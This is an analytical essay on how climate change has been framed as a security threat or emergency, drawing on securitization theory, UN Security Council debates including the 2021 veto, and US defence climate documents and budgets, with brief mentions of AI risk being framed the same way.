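# Climate change as a security threat and an emergency, and what its record suggests for AI risk

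## What it means to treat an issue as a security threat or an emergency

Since 2007, diplomats, armed forces, city councils and campaigners have presented climate change as a threat to security or as an emergency. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, company heads and politicians have described artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms. People who use such language are usually asking for action. In a war or an epidemic, governments close borders, direct factories and rule by decree, and those who call a slower problem an emergency often hope for some of the same speed and force. Scholars of international relations study these attempts as securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies measures outside normal politics.

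### The Copenhagen School's model

The term "securitization" dates from the last years of the Cold War and comes from the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, where Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver worked. Security scholars were then arguing over whether their field should cover only armies and borders or also poverty, migration and the environment. Wæver worried that under the wider view anyone could add to the list until it covered all of politics, as Baele and Thomson recount in *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter. He asked instead how an issue comes to count as a security problem. His answer drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that people sometimes use sentences to do things as well as to describe them. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, gets married by saying it. On Wæver's view, a minister who calls something a matter of national security is likewise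 claiming a right to use means that the rules normally forbid.

How dangerous an issue is does not necessarily determine whether states treat it as a security threat or an emergency. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road accidents, which kill more people each year than terrorists do. States accept road deaths as a fact of life, but since September 2001 they have suspended civil rights and fought wars in response to terrorism.

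Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the full model in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). An actor, usually someone in authority, declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object, which may be a state, a nation, an economy, a species or anything else with a recognised claim to survive. This declaration, called the securitizing move, succeeds only if an audience accepts it. The audience depends on whose agreement the actor needs, and may be voters, a parliament, fellow ministers or other states. If the audience agrees, the actor can take exceptional measures that ordinary rules would not allow. Until then the issue is at most political, and governments handle it through public debate, budgets and ordinary law. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought securitizing an issue should be avoided where possible, because it shortens debate and strengthens whoever holds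 power. Some later critics reply that climate change is dire enough to warrant it.

France went through all the steps of securitization in March 2020. President Emmanuel Macron told the country that it was at war with the coronavirus and that his measures were necessary to protect citizens and the cohesion of the nation, which made the population and the nation the referent objects. The public largely complied, and within a week parliament passed a law creating a "state of health emergency" that let the government restrict movement by decree. Baele and Thomson treat the pandemic as a textbook case of securitization, although the French sequence differed slightly from the textbook one because the lockdown began several days before parliament voted.

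In October 2016, the process stopped after the first step. British commentators presented an ageing Russian fleet sailing down the English Channel as a danger to national security. The press covered the ships at length and a debate followed, but then very little happened, as Ruzicka (2019) notes in *Failed Securitization*. The people raising the alarm had plenty of authority, so a lack of it cannot explain the outcome.

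Ruzicka lists several other reasons why a move may fail. The speaker may misjudge what counts as a threat in that time and place, as someone would who made an accusation of witchcraft in Salem today. The object may be hard to label as a threat, as nuclear weapons are. President Obama called for their abolition but also oversaw a large upgrade of the American arsenal in the name of security. Or the audience may not believe the speaker. In 2014, many Liberians trusted their government so little that they took its warnings about Ebola for lies. Ruzicka also complains that researchers have studied successes almost exclusively, so nobody knows how often moves fail. He names climate change as an issue on which they "have been failing for decades", though whether he is right depends on what counts as failure.

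### The dispute over success

In this literature, "success" means that securitization has taken place, whether or not anyone has averted the threat. Scholars disagree about how to test for it, partly because the 1998 book seems to give more than one test. *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures* (Floyd 2016) collects the passages. In one, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde list emergency action and the breaking of rules among the components of securitization. A page earlier they write that they do not require anyone to adopt an emergency measure, only that the actor argue the threat. A few pages later they leave the decision to the audience. Floyd suggests reconciling these passages by treating an issue as securitized once the audience accepts the threat, but counting the securitization as successful only when exceptional measures follow. A definition that Buzan and Wæver published in 2003,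 quoted in Stritzel (2007), leans towards the less demanding view. It requires securitization to "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures", but does not require that anyone act on the call.

Mark Salter, who studied American counter-terrorism programmes that failed to win acceptance, used a stricter test. The audience must accept both the threat and the remedy, and the actor must gain new or emergency powers. By this test, a government that continues its existing policies under a more alarming name has not securitized the issue.

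Floyd, by contrast, points out that liberal democracies often answer what they call security threats with ordinary policy, and she objects to scholars who tell a government that it has not practised security when the government believes it has. Her own test requires that an actor identify a threat that justifies a response, that the actor or someone under its orders then change behaviour, and that the actor justify the change by pointing to the threat. The change can be small and legal. Without the justification, an observer cannot tell a response to the threat from a policy that the government would have adopted anyway.

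In Floyd's account, securitization also does not depend on an audience's acceptance. She argues that a securitizing move is either a warning to an aggressor or a promise to protect someone, and that neither party's response determines what happens next. If an aggressor heeds the warning, nobody needs to act. A government may go ahead with protection that the people it is meant for do not want; her example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Climate change has human causes but no aggressor who intends the harm, so in her scheme a securitizing move about climate can only be a promise. She also limits such moves to those who can act on a threat themselves or order others to. Campaigners who can do neither make only what she calls "securitizing requests". By that definition, much climate advocacy did not count as a securitizing move, although most writers use the term more loosely, for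 any attempt to present an issue as a threat to survival.

The obvious objection to her test is that if any change of behaviour counts, securitization becomes hard to tell from everyday politics in which someone happens to use the word "security". Michael Williams had already raised a similar worry with Salter, asking whether minor changes in regulation count. Floyd replies that this is a problem only for scholars who think they know the meaning of security better than the people who practise it. Her answer is consistent, but it gives readers no way to tell whether alarm produced anything unusual. She has since narrowed her use of "securitization" for some purposes. In her 2022 *Symposium introduction* to a debate on her book about the ethics of securitization, she concentrates on measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable.

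Whether a move counts as a success can depend on the test used. Suppose a defence minister tells parliament that drought endangers the nation, and polls show that voters agree. The minister then orders military bases to store more water, citing the drought. The move succeeded by the audience test when the voters agreed, and by Floyd's test when the minister gave the order. Salter would call it a failure because no law changed and the minister gained no new power.

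### Three rungs

With no agreed test, it is more useful to record how far an attempt got than to give it a pass or a fail.

| Rung | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Politicians, officials, the press or the public discuss the issue as a threat or an emergency | The alarm over the Russian fleet in 2016 |
| Changed routine | A body with the power to act alters its plans, budget, staff or rules within ordinary law, and gives the threat as a reason | The minister who orders bases to store water |
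| Exceptional measures | A government or international body does something that ordinary rules would not allow | The French lockdown of 2020 |

Floyd's later chapter *When is securitization morally required* similarly distinguishes between talk in political forums, concrete but ordinary measures, and securitization. She considers securitization obligatory only after the ordinary measures have failed.

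The upper two rungs of the scale need to be distinguished carefully. In 2016 Floyd counted three things as exceptional in a liberal democracy: new laws that only the threat makes permissible, grants of emergency powers, and the use of existing security forces or emergency legislation on a problem new to them. The third is too broad. In September 2014 Obama declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a national security priority and announced a military command centre in Liberia. Baele and Thomson class this as extraordinary policy. But Obama compared it to the American response to the Haiti earthquake, and sending troops to help with a foreign disaster broke no rule, so on this scale it is changed routine. An army that starts to plan for floods belongs on the same rung, even if the work is new to its officers.

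Reaching a higher rung does not guarantee a better result, since a government can rule by decree and achieve nothing, while a dull change to a building code may save many lives. The rungs can also come out of order, as when officials change their routines with little public attention. Some scholars think the middle rung follows its own logic, which they call riskification. It means managing a long-term risk through planning and precaution, with no enemy to defeat.

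### Security, emergency, declaration, power

Security framing and emergency framing overlap, and the 1998 model treats urgency as part of what security means. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, notes that scholars still dispute this. In practice, an issue can be framed in one way without the other. Security framing names something to protect and something that endangers it, and it tends to bring in defence ministries and intelligence agencies, but it need not be urgent. Officers who describe climate change as a "threat multiplier", meaning that it worsens other dangers without being an enemy or a direct cause of war, may be planning for the 2050s. Emergency framing presents a problem as requiring drastic action soon. A city council, for example, can declare a climate emergency without mentioning armies or enemies.

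"Security" also has several meanings. The legal scholar J. Benton Heath distinguishes realist, widened, discursive and pluralist approaches, which differ in how far they rely on experts, military methods and exceptional measures, and in how far they treat securitization itself as a problem. Martin shows that American defence officials have treated climate change as a matter of national security, which puts the state first. Other writers prefer "human security", which puts people first, and they distrust secrecy and military responses. Martin wants "global security", with all of humanity as the referent object, which theorists call macrosecuritization. Diplomats who agree that climate change is a security issue can therefore want opposite responses to it.

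The word "emergency" has a different, legal ambiguity, because it can refer to a declaration or to the powers that a declaration may confer. An emergency declaration is a formal statement by a public body that an emergency exists. Emergency powers are legal authorities that a government gains by making such a declaration under a statute or a constitution. Most climate emergency declarations confer no powers. In the United States, a president's declaration can, because Congress has written many statutes with provisions that take effect only during a declared national emergency.

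Two American examples from 2026 show the difference between formally declaring an emergency and framing an issue as one. On 26 August, President Trump signed an executive order declaring a national emergency over the security of the bulk-power system, the high-voltage part of the electricity grid, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a speech on the Senate floor and demanded "bold action from Congress", as The New Republic reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*. A senator's speech has no legal effect, so his declaration was only emergency framing, and Congress could respond with an ordinary law or do nothing.

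### Dates

The UN Security Council held its first debate on climate change in April 2007. In 2019 parliaments and city councils began to declare climate emergencies in large numbers. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on climate and security in December 2021. In January 2025 Trump declared a national energy emergency to expand the supply of energy, especially fossil fuels.

In May 2023, several hundred researchers and company heads signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Sanders gave his speech in 2026.

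## The diplomatic record: climate change at the UN Security Council

Diplomats who want other states to treat something as a threat to peace usually take it to the fifteen-member UN Security Council, because it has powers that no other UN body has. Every member state agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council can order economic sanctions or authorise the use of force once it has determined that something threatens the peace. The General Assembly, where all 193 states have a vote, can for the most part only recommend. Governments negotiate over emissions under a separate treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, where they decide by consensus. A Council that treated emissions as a threat to peace could in principle take the exceptional step of punishing a state for them.

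A resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the Council's members are the audience for a securitizing move. This audience is small and easy to observe because it votes in public, but a single permanent member can reject the move even if every other member accepts it.

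In a piece for Columbia University's school of international affairs (SIPA), the political scientist Sabrina Arias describes what states stand to gain and lose when the Council takes up an issue. She argues that it brings attention and money and makes sanctions and force available. In her example, funding for HIV/AIDS rose sharply after the Council took it up in 2000, but most developing states had no say in the decisions, and the economic and human rights sides of the epidemic got less attention. She contrasts HIV with diseases she says the Council left alone, including Ebola. But the Council passed a resolution on Ebola in 2014 with 134 co-sponsors, the most in its history, according to Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021). That part of her comparison is therefore wrong, or at least out of date. Her account of the trade-off does not depend on Ebola,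 though, and the same hopes and suspicions came up in the climate debates.

### The debates from 2007 to 2020

The United Kingdom held the first debate, on energy, climate and security, in April 2007. *Climate change and environmental security*, a study of the debate, notes that speakers emphasised the danger that a changing climate would lead to conflict. The Council adopted nothing. Twelve Pacific island states then took the subject to the General Assembly instead. In June 2009 the Assembly passed their resolution, which asked the Secretary-General for a comprehensive report, according to Climate Diplomacy's chronology.

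Germany brought climate change back to the Council in July 2011 and obtained a presidential statement, which requires the agreement of all fifteen members and is not binding. *A Climate for Change in the UN Security Council?* (Hardt and Viehoff, 2020) reproduces the main passage, in which the Council voiced concern that any harm done by a changing climate "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats" to peace. The members accepted only that climate change might eventually make some other threats worse. They did not call it a threat in its own right, although the statement also mentioned that low-lying island states could lose territory.

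The Council held no further open debate on climate for seven years. Members who wanted to keep discussing the subject used Arria-formula meetings, informal gatherings where they can hear outside experts and try out controversial topics. They held several between 2013 and 2017, on topics including sea-level rise and rising temperatures. Sweden organised an open debate in July 2018, and the Dominican Republic organised one on disasters in January 2019.

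At a Council meeting in 2019, France, the United Kingdom, Germany, Peru, Poland and Belgium called for a "clearing house" to collect data on regions where climate change might inflame conflict, according to BusinessGreen's *UN security council members mount new push to address climate threat*. Only Russia openly opposed giving the UN such new capabilities.

India, which did not have a seat on the Council that year, made the fullest case against in the January debate. Its representative quoted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, which had called the evidence on climate and violence "contested" in its fifth assessment. According to the summary on PreventionWeb, he added that thinking in security terms tends to produce military responses and sets states against each other on a problem they can only solve together. He also objected to moving climate law-making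 to an unrepresentative body that deliberates in secret. Lucile Maertens, who studies international organisations, quotes another part of the speech, in which he conceded that securitizing climate change might raise public awareness but doubted that it offered a "quick fix". Diplomats had adopted the scholars' term "securitizing", mostly to describe something to avoid.

In June 2020, ten of the fifteen members announced a joint initiative on climate-related security risks. They were Belgium, the Dominican Republic, Estonia, France, Germany, Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Hardt (2021), in *The United Nations Security Council at the Forefront of (Climate) Change?*, compared what they said with what they wanted done. Some of their language was as strong as any securitizing move. Belgium called climate change "our most existential challenge",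 and at the debate Germany hosted in July, its speaker said that "the time for diplomatic patience is therefore over". But the ten asked for regular reporting by the Secretary-General, better conflict analysis, a special envoy and an expert group. Hardt also notes that they never spelled out a threat to humanity as a whole. They wanted to protect the stability of states and societies, mainly from conflict.

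Germany had prepared a draft resolution that year but did not present it. Hardt cites informal sources and press reports that the United States under President Trump had announced it would veto the draft. In an article published in October 2021, she still thought the members' views had enough in common to make agreement likely soon. She had some reason to think so, because her earlier research with Viehoff had found that all fifteen members of the 2020 Council acknowledged some link between climate and security. However, a government's acknowledgement of a link did not reliably predict how it would vote on giving the Council a role.

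### The veto of 13 December 2021

Ireland and Niger, both elected members, wrote the next draft resolution after the Irish prime minister chaired a Council meeting on climate in September 2021. In the Government of Ireland's statement after the vote, *Resolution on Climate not adopted by the UN Security Council*, Foreign Minister Simon Coveney described it as the first Council resolution on climate and security. Under the draft, the Secretary-General would have made climate-related security risk central to the UN's conflict-prevention strategies and reported on the subject by December 2023. The sponsors largely confined the draft to places and operations that the Council already dealt with. *Russia’s ‘nyet’ does not mean climate security is off the Security Council*, from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, notes that it was narrower than the German draft.

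Accounts differ on how much was at stake. Arias says the draft defined climate change as a threat to international peace and would have made sanctions over harmful climate practices possible. Crisis Group calls it relatively modest, and Ireland's ambassador called it "a modest step". The sponsors' requests, which were for planning, analysis and a report, support the second description. The sponsors did write of "a key risk to global peace, security and stability" (quoted in WHDH's *Russia vetoes UN resolution linking climate change, security*), and an official press account describes the Council as acting under Chapter VII when it voted. But the Council can use its Chapter VII powers only if it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and any sanctions would have needed another resolution, which any permanent member could have vetoed. Arias's description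 is closer to what opponents feared might follow than to what the sponsors requested.

Twelve Security Council members voted for the draft resolution on climate-related security risk, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*). The draft had three more votes than it needed, but Russia vetoed it. Crisis Group counted 113 co-sponsors, more than for any other Council draft except the Ebola resolution. Support was strongest in Europe, but nearly two thirds of Latin American and Caribbean states and 26 of the 54 African states also co-sponsored the draft.

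The three governments that withheld their support gave different reasons. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, objected to "a generic, automatic connection between climate change and international security", as VOA reported. He told the Council that countries become unstable for complicated reasons of their own, and that a general text on climate would draw attention away from those reasons without helping anyone. He wanted the subject left to the climate convention, and he accused Western states of trying to evade responsibility for their actions. The Russian mission nonetheless stated that it "fully" shared international concern about the effects of climate change, according to Interfax's *Russia votes against draft UN resolution on climate* (2021).

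India's main concern was who would make the decisions. Its ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, argued that the draft would give responsibility to a body that neither works by consensus nor reflects the interests of developing countries. He also saw the draft as a distraction from climate finance. He said developed countries had fallen well short of their promises and should provide $1 trillion.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called the connection between climate and conflict complex and warned against the "securitization" of climate issues. He thought the most important step was to cut emissions. In his view, the draft addressed neither that nor the principle that countries which have polluted more owe more, so it might give rich states a new excuse. He was content for the Council to keep discussing climate in connection with particular countries.

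The supporters replied that they were not taking anything away from the climate convention. Ireland argued that the Council would use tools it already had. Norway said the aim was to prepare conflict prevention for a changing climate and leave other UN bodies to their own tasks. Estonia pointed out that climate change threatens the existence of some island states. Niger's ambassador, Abdou Abarry, asked why the Council could pass a resolution on COVID-19 but not on climate. That precedent was less encouraging than he implied, since the United States and China had held up the COVID-19 resolution for months, according to Crisis Group.

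Kenya voted in favour but did not co-sponsor, because it thought it risky to pass such a text without broad agreement. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, said African states had swallowed "a bitter pill" over developed countries' commitments at the Glasgow climate summit a month earlier, with the backing of some of the governments that now championed climate action in the Council. He asked what had changed for those governments since.

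Russia and India complained that the evidence for a link was too thin, but the report that the draft requested would have examined that evidence. The complaint about representation is harder to dismiss, since a Council resolution would have bound states that had no vote on it. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, thought the opponents had a point about representation and about the risk of enabling coercive interventions. It advised the United States and Europe to look for smaller steps that the opponents could accept.

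Public speeches contain only the reasons governments are willing to give, but Crisis Group reported on the diplomacy behind them. China had joined Russia and India in formally objecting to holding a vote. It then abstained after other members, apparently including the United States, warned that voting against the draft would damage its standing in climate diplomacy. France had supported the draft in negotiations but declined to co-sponsor it because it feared that a veto would set the subject back, and it urged Ireland to avoid a showdown. Someone who read only the official record might take China's abstention as purely an expression of its views on climate and conflict.

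### Which states use security language

Arias (2022) argues in *Who Securitizes?* that states reframe an issue when the new frame would give them more control over the agenda. If climate change moves from the General Assembly to the Security Council, 178 governments lose their vote on it, and the five permanent members gain the most. One might instead expect from the 1998 model that the states most endangered by climate change would press hardest to have it treated as a security threat.

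She tested this by using a machine-learning model to analyse all the speeches about climate change at the General Assembly's annual meetings from 1970 to 2014. Security concerns made up a little over 15 per cent of the climate debate. The permanent members were 5.4 percentage points more likely than other states to present climate change as a security matter, while small island developing states, such as Tuvalu and the Maldives, were 6.4 points less likely to do so. Both gaps are substantial relative to the overall share. Arias concludes that the debate as a whole was not securitized and that the Council will probably not play a large part in climate policy.

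Some later work disagrees with Arias about the islands. *Securitising Climate Change* (2025), a paper on Pacific island states, credits them with shaping the global response by securitizing the issue. Rasheed (2023) thinks the way small islands have taken part in the Council's debate could help others move beyond traditional ideas of security. The disagreement is partly over words, since Arias accepts that island states talk about rising seas as a danger to their security. She claims that they do so without suggesting that the Council should take charge.

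Island governments' actions mostly fit that claim. The Pacific states took their 2009 resolution to the General Assembly. In the Council's 2020 debate, the Dominican Republic and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines did call the loss of their land an "existential threat", but both held elected seats at the time, so a larger role for the Council would have given them more say too. Vanuatu later led a campaign in the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what legal obligations states have on climate change. The Assembly made the request in March 2023, and the Court gave its advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, as Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) recounts.

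Her argument explains the permanent members less well, because they do not act as a bloc. *Climate Change and Security Debates in the United Nations Security Council*, a study of their statements from 2007 to 2021, contends that France and the United Kingdom effectively shape the discussion. Russia would also gain power from a larger Council agenda, yet it cast the veto. Arias's explanation is that permanent members worry about legitimacy and hold back unless most other states support them, so as not to appear to overreach. But a majority of states, 113 of 193, had co-sponsored the draft. A government can probably support a report without wanting the Council to run climate policy, but then the 2021 vote was a weak test of her theory, because the draft offered the Council so little control. The speeches she studied also end in 2014, before most of the Council's debates and before the ten-member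 initiative.

### What the Council did without a general resolution

While the general question stayed blocked, the Council mentioned climate change in its texts on particular places. Hardt and Viehoff list six resolutions from 2017 to 2019 that mention how climate change, natural disasters or other ecological change affect stability.

| Year | Resolution | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2349 | Lake Chad Basin |
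| 2018 | 2429 | Darfur, Sudan |
| 2019 | 2461 | Somalia |
| 2019 | 2480 | Mali |
| 2019 | 2499 | Central African Republic |
| 2019 | 2502 | Democratic Republic of the Congo |

After the veto, some diplomats expected Russia, India and China to resist such references more firmly to avoid setting precedents. Whether or not they did, the references continued. In *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council*, Kyed and Chambers (2026) count eleven missions whose work now reflects climate concerns, although climate change has never had its own formal mandate.

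In 2018 the UN's political department, development programme and environment programme also set up the Climate Security Mechanism, which did not need a Council vote. This joint office in New York helps the rest of the UN include climate risks in its analysis and planning. It convenes an informal group of more than twenty UN bodies that meets every two months to compare experiences. The same year, sympathetic governments formed a Group of Friends on Climate and Security, led by Germany and Nauru.

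All the places in the table are in Africa. Maertens and Hardt found the same pattern in the Council's debates from 2007 to 2020 in *Climate change and security within the United Nations*. Speakers acknowledged that climate change was a global danger but concentrated on small islands and on poor countries already affected by conflict. The threat they described most consistently was conflict. Most of the responses they proposed were climate policies, but a few were military, such as Indonesia's 2019 suggestion that the UN equip peacekeepers for "climate peace missions". Despite many attempts, the Council never recognised climate change as a problem that permanently affects all its work.

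Even the opponents could accept the regional version. Just before the 2021 vote, Russia put forward its own text on instability in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, which included environmental causes. China proposed to continue country by country. One reason may be that this version places no demands on the large emitters. If drought in Mali is the security problem, the response is a better-informed mission in Mali, and no permanent member has to discuss its own emissions. Kimani touched on this when he asked that future work cover the countries causing climate change as well as those suffering from it.

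On the three-rung scale, the Council gave climate change considerable attention and changed some of its routines. It took no exceptional measures, and the sponsors of the 2021 draft did not ask for any. Votes, speeches and mandates are good evidence on these points because they record what governments were prepared to say and sign. They cannot show whether a mission that monitors drought has prevented any fighting, which would require evidence from the places concerned. They also cannot show whether the debates influenced emissions, because governments set climate policy elsewhere and for many reasons.

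### The position in 2025 and 2026

The United States has since replaced Russia as the main obstacle. In December 2021 the American ambassador told the Council that Russia could block one resolution but that "the global movement cannot be stopped". When the Council discussed climate and security again on 6 November 2025, the American representative wanted to take the UN "back to basics", according to the UN summary. He also said that one permanent member, which can only have been China, produces more than 26 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. China's delegate said that drought and other climate disasters had made parts of Africa less stable, and repeated that the Council could examine such links case by case.

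The Planetary Security Initiative (2026), a network that promotes work on climate and security, finds China increasingly willing to acknowledge climate-related security risks, especially when African members raise them. It considers the Trump administration, with its funding cuts, the bigger problem. It advised Denmark, an elected member, and other supporters to protect what they had through an informal expert group, joint pledges and the wording already in mandates. Within about five years, the United States has threatened to veto a climate resolution, voted for one and turned against the subject again, so a count of supportive and opposed permanent members is reliable only until the next US election.

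The Council also has trouble acting on subjects other than climate. Divisions among its members limited its response to some of the most serious wars of 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast, January 2026* (2026). Denmark, which held the presidency in August 2026, planned its main debate on food crises, according to Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast, August 2026* (2026).

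The British government, which opened the Security Council's first debate on climate change in 2007, is again calling climate change a security threat, mostly outside the Council. It has appointed Madeleine Alessandri, a former chair of its Joint Intelligence Committee, as special representative for climate security. At New York Climate Week in September 2026, Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, called climate change and the loss of nature an urgent national security issue, in a speech published as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *What climate security means now* (2026). In November he told ministers at the annual climate summit in Antalya that they should treat climate breakdown as "a global security issue" and that they were "breaking new ground". In that speech, published as *Foreign Secretary speech on climate security at COP31* (Miliband, 2026), he was unusually open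 that he saw the security argument partly as a way to build a wider coalition for climate action. His proposals concerned climate finance. He said that countries in the most severe crises receive $2 per person, compared with $162 in countries that are not in crisis, and he wanted to overhaul the system.

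## Military and intelligence documents: what security institutions did with climate risk

Retired American officers had made much of Miliband's argument nineteen years before he told the ministers in Antalya that they were breaking new ground. On 16 April 2007, the month of the Security Council's first climate debate, eleven former admirals and generals signed a report called *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (EPOnline, *Report Calls Global Warming 'Serious National Security Threat'*, 2007). Armed forces and intelligence agencies have written about the subject at length since then. Their documents are useful evidence because, unlike most speeches, they often assign someone a task and sometimes provide a budget for it.

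### What the documents asked for

The officers formed an advisory board for CNA, a non-profit that analyses national security. They called climate change a "threat multiplier for instability" in some of the world's most volatile regions, and the phrase has been used ever since. They meant that drought, failed harvests and migration would further weaken already weak governments, that extremists would take advantage, and that American forces might have to intervene.

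The board's chairman, General Gordon Sullivan, a former army chief of staff, compared climate change with the Cold War. The United States had spent billions of dollars to prevent a Soviet missile attack, which was unlikely but would have been catastrophic. He thought climate damage would be catastrophic too, and was likely if nobody acted. He objected to waiting for perfect forecasts, because officers never have complete certainty and waiting for it ends badly on the battlefield. His argument is about managing a risk rather than defeating an enemy, so it is closer to riskification than to securitization.

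CNA (2007) made five recommendations:

- national security strategies and intelligence estimates should cover climate change
- the United States should help to stabilise the climate, including by setting long-term targets for cutting emissions
- it should help poorer countries to cope
- the Pentagon should use less fuel
- the Pentagon should assess what rising seas and extreme weather would do to its bases over the next 30 to 40 years

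The Pentagon could carry out the last two by itself. Emissions targets needed the president and Congress.

The Pentagon's work on adaptation began with its main strategy review in 2010. In October 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel released the Department of Defense's *2014 Climate Change Adaptation Roadmap* (2014). His foreword adopted the term "threat multiplier", although he had also said that climate change "does not directly cause conflict". The department set three goals: to find out how climate change affected it, to account for those effects in its plans, and to work with others on the problem. Much of the detail concerned property. Officials had almost finished surveying more than 7,000 bases and other sites for vulnerability. At Hampton Roads in Virginia, which has the largest concentration of American military sites in the world and already floods regularly, they were starting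 to prepare for 1.5 feet of sea-level rise within 20 to 50 years. The deputy under secretary for installations and environment was in charge of carrying out the plan. The department dealt with its own emissions in a separate sustainability plan.

Stronger language came in October 2021, when four parts of the US government released reports on climate and security in a single week (Nevitt, 2021, *What You Need to Know About the New Climate Security Reports*). President Biden had ordered them in two executive orders. In the foreword to the Department of Defense's *Climate Risk Analysis* (2021), Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin wrote that the country "must tackle the existential threat of climate change". His department proposed including climate in its defence strategy, contingency plans, budget guidance, war games and work with allies. Officers designing a war game, for example, might allow for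 aircraft that carry less in hotter air, or for a longer monsoon that delays medical evacuations by road. The department expected to often play only a supporting role to civilian agencies.

The intelligence agencies were more restrained. The National Intelligence Council's *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (2021) was the first National Intelligence Estimate on climate change and gave the consensus view of all 18 parts of the intelligence community, according to the White House's *Prioritizing Climate in Foreign Policy and National Security* (2021). The agencies expected governments to argue over who should cut emissions and who should pay, so they saw climate policy itself as a source of tension. They also expected sharper disputes over the Arctic, water and migration, and more instability in poor countries.

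They accepted the government scientists' high confidence in projections of global temperature. But they had only "low to moderate confidence" in how the physical effects would affect American security interests, because people and governments are hard to predict. They also declined to rely on what they called small minority views among scientists, which ranged from denying climate change to calling it a near-term existential threat to humanity. This does not strictly contradict Austin, who did not say whose existence was in danger or when. Still, the same government expressed two quite different levels of alarm in the same month, and anyone who cites "the security establishment" on climate has to choose between them.

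Less than two months later, Russia defended its veto in the Security Council by rejecting any automatic link between climate and security, but the American agencies had not claimed one. The two positions differ over Sullivan's point that planners should act on incomplete information, and Russia also objected to the Council doing the planning.

NATO took a similar approach to the Pentagon's. At their Brussels summit in June 2021, its leaders called climate change a threat multiplier and one of the "defining challenges" of the time, according to the Planetary Security Initiative's *NATO Leaders Reaffirm Importance of Climate Security at Key Summit* (2021). The alliance also adopted an action plan to include climate change in its political and military work.

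### The money

The Pentagon allotted about 0.61 per cent of its budget request for the 2024 financial year to reducing climate risk. The request, which it sent to Congress in March 2023, totalled $842.0 billion, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2023). A companion volume, the department's *Enhancing Combat Capability* (2023), lists $5.13 billion for this purpose. The same request included slightly more, $5.3 billion, for the new B-21 bomber alone.

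The figures for the year before come from the Department of Defense's *Meeting the Climate Challenge* (2022).

| Purpose | 2023 request | 2024 request | Share of 2024 climate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases: resilience, energy and adaptation | $1,974m | $3,656m | 71% |
| Energy use of existing vehicles, ships and aircraft | $247m | $106m | 2% |
| Research and development | $807m | $1,315m | 26% |
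| War games, exercises and disaster preparation | $28m | $55m | 1% |
| Total | $3,056m | $5,132m | 100% |

The department had identified $617 million in similar categories for 2022, so the total seems to have grown eightfold in two years. But Conger (2022) cautions in *Unpacking the Pentagon's $3.1 Billion Climate Request*, an analysis for the Center for Climate & Security, that the categories' contents changed between 2022 and 2023, which makes those two years hard to compare.

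Conger also questions some of what the Pentagon counted. Under energy savings contracts, private companies pay for efficiency work on a base and the Pentagon repays them out of the savings on its bills. Conger finds these repayments "an awkward fit" in a climate budget. Together with similar contracts with utilities, they came to $476 million in the 2023 request and $654 million in 2024. The department notes that its energy bills would have been higher by at least as much without the projects. The 2024 climate budget also includes $127 million for a water treatment plant at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, and $72 million for two child centres, which the department classed as pilots for buildings that use very little energy.

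Without the contracts, the water plant and the child centres, the request falls to $4.28 billion, or 0.51 per cent of the defence budget. Conger points out that the Pentagon also left out nearly all of its construction budget, even though new buildings that follow stricter codes will stand up better to storms. The share could be higher or lower than 0.61 per cent, depending on what one counts, but climate was a small item either way.

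Many of the projects would also make sense in a stable climate. One of the largest programmes, at $634 million, mostly builds microgrids, which keep a base supplied with electricity when a hurricane or a cyberattack takes down the public grid. War games, exercises and disaster preparation, which are closer to what Austin's department had promised in 2021, accounted for about one dollar in every 15,000 of the defence request. Rewriting a contingency plan takes little more than staff time, so the small share is less damning than it sounds.

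In 2023 officials requested about two thirds more money than in 2022, but they toned down the language on climate. They replaced the title *Meeting the Climate Challenge* with *Enhancing Combat Capability*. They cut "and provide climate benefits" from a commitment to solutions that "are mission essential", and dropped a line about using the microgrid programme to lower carbon emissions. Republicans had taken control of the House of Representatives between the two requests, so the new wording was probably meant for Congress.

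A budget request is good evidence of what a department wants and what it is willing to call climate spending. It does not show how much Congress granted, how much the department spent, or what it would have built anyway. Relabelling an old energy contract as climate spending would fail Floyd's test for securitization, because the department would be giving the justification without changing its behaviour.

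Strategy documents have a similar weakness, since officials can promise to integrate climate into everything and then do it slowly or not at all. In the 2020 financial year, Congress required the Pentagon to include climate resilience in the master plans for its bases. Two years later, Conger found that the department had "moved very slowly". Officials needed the plans to decide which sea walls, drains and power lines to pay for next.

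Even so, some routines changed. The Pentagon surveyed its sites, built a tool to assess their exposure to climate hazards and put money into backup power. Nobody in these documents asked for exceptional measures. The Pentagon did all of this under ordinary budgets and law, which places it on the middle rung of the scale.

### Adapting to warming without slowing it

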